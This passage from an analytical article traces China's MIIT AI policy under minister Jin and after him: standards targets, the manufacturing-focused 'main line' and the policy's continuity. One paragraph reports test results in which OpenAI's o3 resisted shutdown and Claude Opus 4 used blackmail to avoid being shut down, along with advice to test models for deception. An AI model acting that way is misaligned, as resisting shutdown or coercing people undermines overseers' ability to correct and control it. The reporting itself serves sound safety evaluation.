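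People at MIIT's research institutes did discuss these risks in Jin's time. Hu Guodong, an official at the ministry's CCID institute, wrote in the newspaper 中国电子报 in September 2024 that AI anquan included national sovereignty, supply chains, ideology, and energy and resources, a far wider range than the hackers and faulty products covered in the 2017 plan. He wanted AI in power grids, transport and finance to have mechanisms for people to take over promptly. He mentioned Henry Kissinger's warning about potentially catastrophic consequences, but in a survey of international concerns rather than in his own proposals.

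In December 2024, an industry alliance published voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. Twenty-two companies had signed them by the time of its 2026 report. The commitments cover six areas, including research on frontier safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced models.

The same report, published after Jin had left, treats loss of control as a real technical problem. It describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases to avoid being shut down. CAICT advises companies that develop models to test for deception, for instance by making it hard for a model to tell whether it is being evaluated.

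### How far MIIT has met its 2026 targets

The 2024 guidelines set three targets for 2026: at least 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in drafting at least 20 international standards. The January draft also called for at least 60% of planned projects on key shared technologies and on applications to produce standards, but MIIT dropped that target.

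MIIT's 2017 action plan set a 2020 deadline for an initial standards system and a third-party testing platform. Guidelines issued in 2020 moved the deadline for the initial system to 2023 and included plans for a testing and verification platform for standards. The two systems are not identical, because the later one extended to fields such as courts that the action plan did not cover, but the 2020 deadline had evidently been too early.

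The most recent figure for the 2026 targets comes from Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT. He said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This total includes standards from before the guidelines, so it does not show how many are new. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes a database of 200 domestic standards that MIIT's committee released in 2025. Comparing the two figures does not help, because the database may count standards that Xin did not consider "key".

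The target of 50 looks attainable at the recent pace. On 30 April 2026 the market regulator, SAMR, approved 16 documents in a single notice, *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026). But these are guidance documents, which carry less weight than full national standards, and MIIT may or may not count them towards the 50. Xinhua's report of Xin's remarks gives no figures for the other two targets. Those targets are less demanding, since a company can "promote" a standard with little effort and taking part in an international standard is much easier than shaping it.

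The first document listed in the notice is close to what MIIT wanted in 2017. It belongs to a series for grading the intelligence of AI "terminals", or user devices. MIIT released the grading standard with the market regulator and the Ministry of Commerce in May, according to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026). The 2017 plan had called for testing how intelligent products were but gave no scale for measuring this.

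## What Jin said about AI, and how much of the policy was his

Jin made his main public statements on AI in 2024. In January he gave an interview to the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. In February he published a long article on new industrialization, and on 5 July he took questions at a State Council press conference. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has translated the interview and the article.

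In *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress*, Jin wrote that China had missed three industrial revolutions and now had a chance to be early in a new one, led by AI. He thought China was well placed because it had a lot of data, a huge domestic market and many manufacturers that needed to modernise. He wrote that the most important next use of large models would be in production, where he expected fierce international competition. In the January interview he had called production only "one" focus. But both texts use economic statistics that stop at November 2023, so his staff probably prepared them at about the same time, and the stronger wording may not mean he had changed his mind.

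He also acknowledged weaknesses. "There are still outstanding shortcomings in key core technologies and basic industrial capabilities," he said in July, according to the South China Morning Post's *China seeks to hop tech hurdles with robots, 6G* (2024). The remark nearly repeated a line from the February article. In January and February he had included AI among "future industries", with humanoid robots and the metaverse, but in the July answer that MIIT's newspaper printed, he put it among "emerging industries", with new materials and connected electric vehicles. Humanoid robots and the metaverse stayed on the future list, according to China Daily's *Firms to get support for future tech, products* (2024). By mid-2024, then, Jin was describing AI as a business to expand, though he still wanted research on its foundations.

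That same month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Jin launched an industrial AI centre with UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. The centre was probably the "centre of excellence" of a global industrial AI alliance that the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission listed among the city's AI work for 2024.

### The "main line"

Jin's wording comes closest to the 2017 plan in a sentence about the "main line" (*zhuxian*) of AI policy, a term Chinese officials use for the theme that runs through a programme. MIIT's main line in 2017 was the deep integration of information technology and manufacturing technology, which Jin changed in January 2024 to the deep integration of AI and manufacturing. He added that smart manufacturing should be the "main direction of attack" and that practical uses should drive the technology's development. He also called for both general large models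 and specialised ones for particular fields.

English readers can easily miss this because the translated interview, CSIS's *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), lacks the sentence and goes straight from helping small companies digitise to building smart factories. The translation of the February article includes the sentence but renders "large models" as "LLMs", which is narrower than the Chinese.

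Large models are the new part. MIIT's 2017 plan listed separate products for translating, recognising speech and reading scans, while Jin wanted companies to adapt large models to each industry's needs.

The rest of the sentence predates the 2017 plan. "Made in China 2025", published in 2015, already took the deep integration of new-generation information technology and manufacturing as its main line, and smart manufacturing as its main direction of attack. Jin's sentence repeats both parts, with AI in place of information technology, so he could have taken them from the 2015 strategy rather than the 2017 plan.

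A State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang in January 2024 also adopted the new version of the formula, with AI and manufacturing as the main line, smart manufacturing as the direction of attack and practical uses as the pull. Ministries usually draft the papers that the State Council discusses, so the wording may have originally come from MIIT.

The formula has changed again since Jin left. In October 2026, MIIT described its main approach as letting applications lead, with manufacturing as the "main battlefield".

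| Year | Where | "Main line" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | "Made in China 2025" | Integrating new-generation information technology with manufacturing |
| 2017 | MIIT's action plan | Integrating information technology with manufacturing technology |
| 2024 | Jin's interview and article | Integrating AI with manufacturing |
| 2026 | MIIT under Li Lecheng | Letting applications lead |

### What Jin left out

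Jin's February article does not mention the 2017 plan or AI ethics, and neither does the passage on AI in the January interview. The China Daily and South China Morning Post reports of the July press conference do not mention them either.

Jin did use the word *anquan*. In the part of the article about AI and digital technology, it refers to protecting industrial data and applications. Elsewhere it mostly concerns supply chains, which he wanted China to be able to control itself. This use of the word is broader than the 2017 plan's, which covered hackers and accidents, but it has nothing to do with how an AI system behaves. Jin also urged industries in which China leads to find the "risk points" in new technological breakthroughs, by which he meant the risk that competitors would overtake them.

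A month before the July press conference, the ministry had issued standards guidelines with a part on safety and governance, so it wasn't ignoring AI safety. Jin was talking about industrial growth, and reporters at the press conference asked him about growth. If he had a personal interest in AI ethics or in loss of control, he didn't show it on these occasions.

### Where the continuity came from

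The themes that AI policy under Jin shares with the 2017 plan could have come from the plan itself, from MIIT's much older manufacturing agenda, or from the Party leadership. More than one of these could be true, and each explains some of the evidence best.

The best evidence for the plan's own influence is the 2021 chip target, although it was set a year before Jin arrived. The target repeated the plan's figure of 128 trillion operations per second. A general enthusiasm for manufacturing would not explain the identical figure, so somebody was very likely working from the plan's text.

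The results that the ministry reported are a weaker link to the 2017 plan. At the July 2024 press conference, vice minister Xin Guobin said that model factories for large aircraft, electric cars and high-speed trains had cut product development time by about 30%. The 2017 plan had aimed to cut it by 20% in digital workshops. Xin was describing some of the country's best factories, so his figure doesn't show that the target was met more widely. The shared aim is also weak evidence of a link, because almost any programme of factory upgrading would aim for faster development.

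The long-standing agenda explains the shared vocabulary better. China created MIIT in 2008 in part to bring information technology and industry together, and this is still the basic idea behind the "main line". An article from about 2017 in CSIS's collection reviews five years of industry and information technology policy and names its goals as a "manufacturing power" and a "cyberpower". Jin named much the same goals in 2024. On this view, the 2017 plan and Jin's policy are similar because the same ministry applied its usual approach to AI both times.

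MIIT always cared about manufacturing, but that does not explain why its AI policy became more narrowly focused on it between 2023 and 2024. In January 2023, "Robot+" still covered farms, hospitals and schools, while the industry uses listed in the July 2024 call for projects were all in manufacturing.

Between the two, on 22 and 23 September 2023, the Party's Central Committee held a national conference on new industrialization, which Jin said was the first on this theme. Xi Jinping sent instructions and Li Qiang gave a speech. Jin described 2024 as an important year for carrying out the conference's decisions, and the ministry's call for projects that year cited Xi's statements on new industrialization. The conference is therefore a plausible explanation for the change in emphasis, although the humanoid robot guidelines that MIIT issued a month later still included healthcare and farming.

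Jin's language also closely followed the leadership's. On 4 July 2024, Li Qiang quoted a 2018 letter in which Xi said AI was "injecting new momentum into economic and social development" and profoundly changing how people work and live, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). The next day Jin told reporters almost exactly the same thing, without naming Xi in that part of his answer.

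Jin's crediting an idea to Xi is much weaker evidence of where it came from. Chinese ministers routinely credit Xi, and Jin devoted the whole first part of his February article to Xi's thinking. There he attributes to Xi the idea that smart manufacturing should be the main direction of attack. But that phrase was in "Made in China 2025", whose drafting MIIT had led. The ministry's ideas can reach the leadership and return as instructions, which makes it hard to say whose they were. Jin does not attribute the sentence about the main line to Xi.

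Most likely, the ministry supplied most of the content, and the leadership supplied the name "new industrialization" and the urgency. The 2017 plan was an earlier product of the same agenda. Its separate influence is clear only in a few technical details, such as the chip figure.

### MIIT's AI policy since Jin

Li Lecheng was still minister in late August 2026, when he chaired a meeting of manufacturers at MIIT. If the policy had been mainly Jin's, it should have changed noticeably after Jin left and Li took over.

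MIIT's AI policy changed rather little at first after Jin. In 2025, after the State Council had issued its national "AI+" policy, vice minister Zhang Yunming said MIIT would support work on advanced chips and industrial algorithms, build better datasets, and develop humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces, Huanqiu reported. It would also draft a plan for "AI + Manufacturing". Nearly all of this continues work from Jin's time. Zhang also promised research on the safety of large models and help for companies in guarding against ethical risks, both of which Jin's own speeches had left out. Asked about factory jobs, he said AI might replace some repetitive or dangerous work but would create new occupations.

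The result was a set of opinions on "AI + Manufacturing", which MIIT and seven other bodies dated 25 December 2025 and published in January 2026. The goal is for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general large models by 2027, alongside models for particular industries. Jin had paired general and specialised models in January 2024, and the opinions added a number. Other goals include 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical applications to promote across industry, and a secure and reliable supply of core AI technology. The 2017 plan also included shared training data, but its targets were mainly for what products could do, while the 2025 targets are for how widely factories use AI.

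In June 2026 the ministry issued another three-year plan, for AI in telecommunications. It has 17 tasks in four areas and runs to 2028, according to Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026). One target is at least 75% coverage within metropolitan areas for access to computing power with a one-millisecond delay. The format is much like that of the 2017 plan, which had four main tasks and also ran for three years. But Chinese ministries often write three-year plans, so the similarity reflects common practice more than the 2017 plan's influence. In 2017 MIIT treated networks mainly as support for AI, whereas it now also wants AI to run the networks.

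MIIT has done more on AI ethics and global governance since Jin left than it did under him. In August 2026, Xin said that the ministry was organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities and that many countries had responded well to a new international action plan on AI ethics. Li represented MIIT at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. None of this has a precedent in the 2017 plan.

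More money is also available than in 2017. MIIT gave the 2017 plan no budget of its own, but by October 2026 it could cite a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. The ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with over 6,600 companies. By that figure, China has already passed the State Council's 2017 target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The total is more than twenty times what the ministry reported for the end of 2019, while the number of companies has grown only about two and a half times. Some of the growth in value may therefore come from a broader definition of the "core" industry.

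Getting factories to use AI has been harder. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, said in October that nearly half of "AI+" applications had not got beyond the pilot stage. The ministry responded with a catalogue of more than 1,000 uses in 20 industrial fields, sorted into those ready to copy, on trial or under development. Yu Xiaohui, another vice minister, wanted a 2026 edition of the AI standards guidelines published soon, only two years after the version MIIT issued under Jin.

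So the main goals outlasted Jin, which suggests that they belonged to the ministry and the leadership more than to him. He may still have influenced them, because a policy he persuaded his colleagues to support could also have continued after he left, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from one he inherited. MIIT's drafting records might show which happened, but they are not public.

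In mid-October 2026, MIIT was still promoting AI that "empowers new industrialization", a favourite phrase of Jin, its former minister. Two weeks later, according to Chinese media, the Central Committee confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him from the Party. Officials would have had good reason to drop the phrase if they had thought of it as Jin's, so its continued use is a small piece of evidence that they did not.
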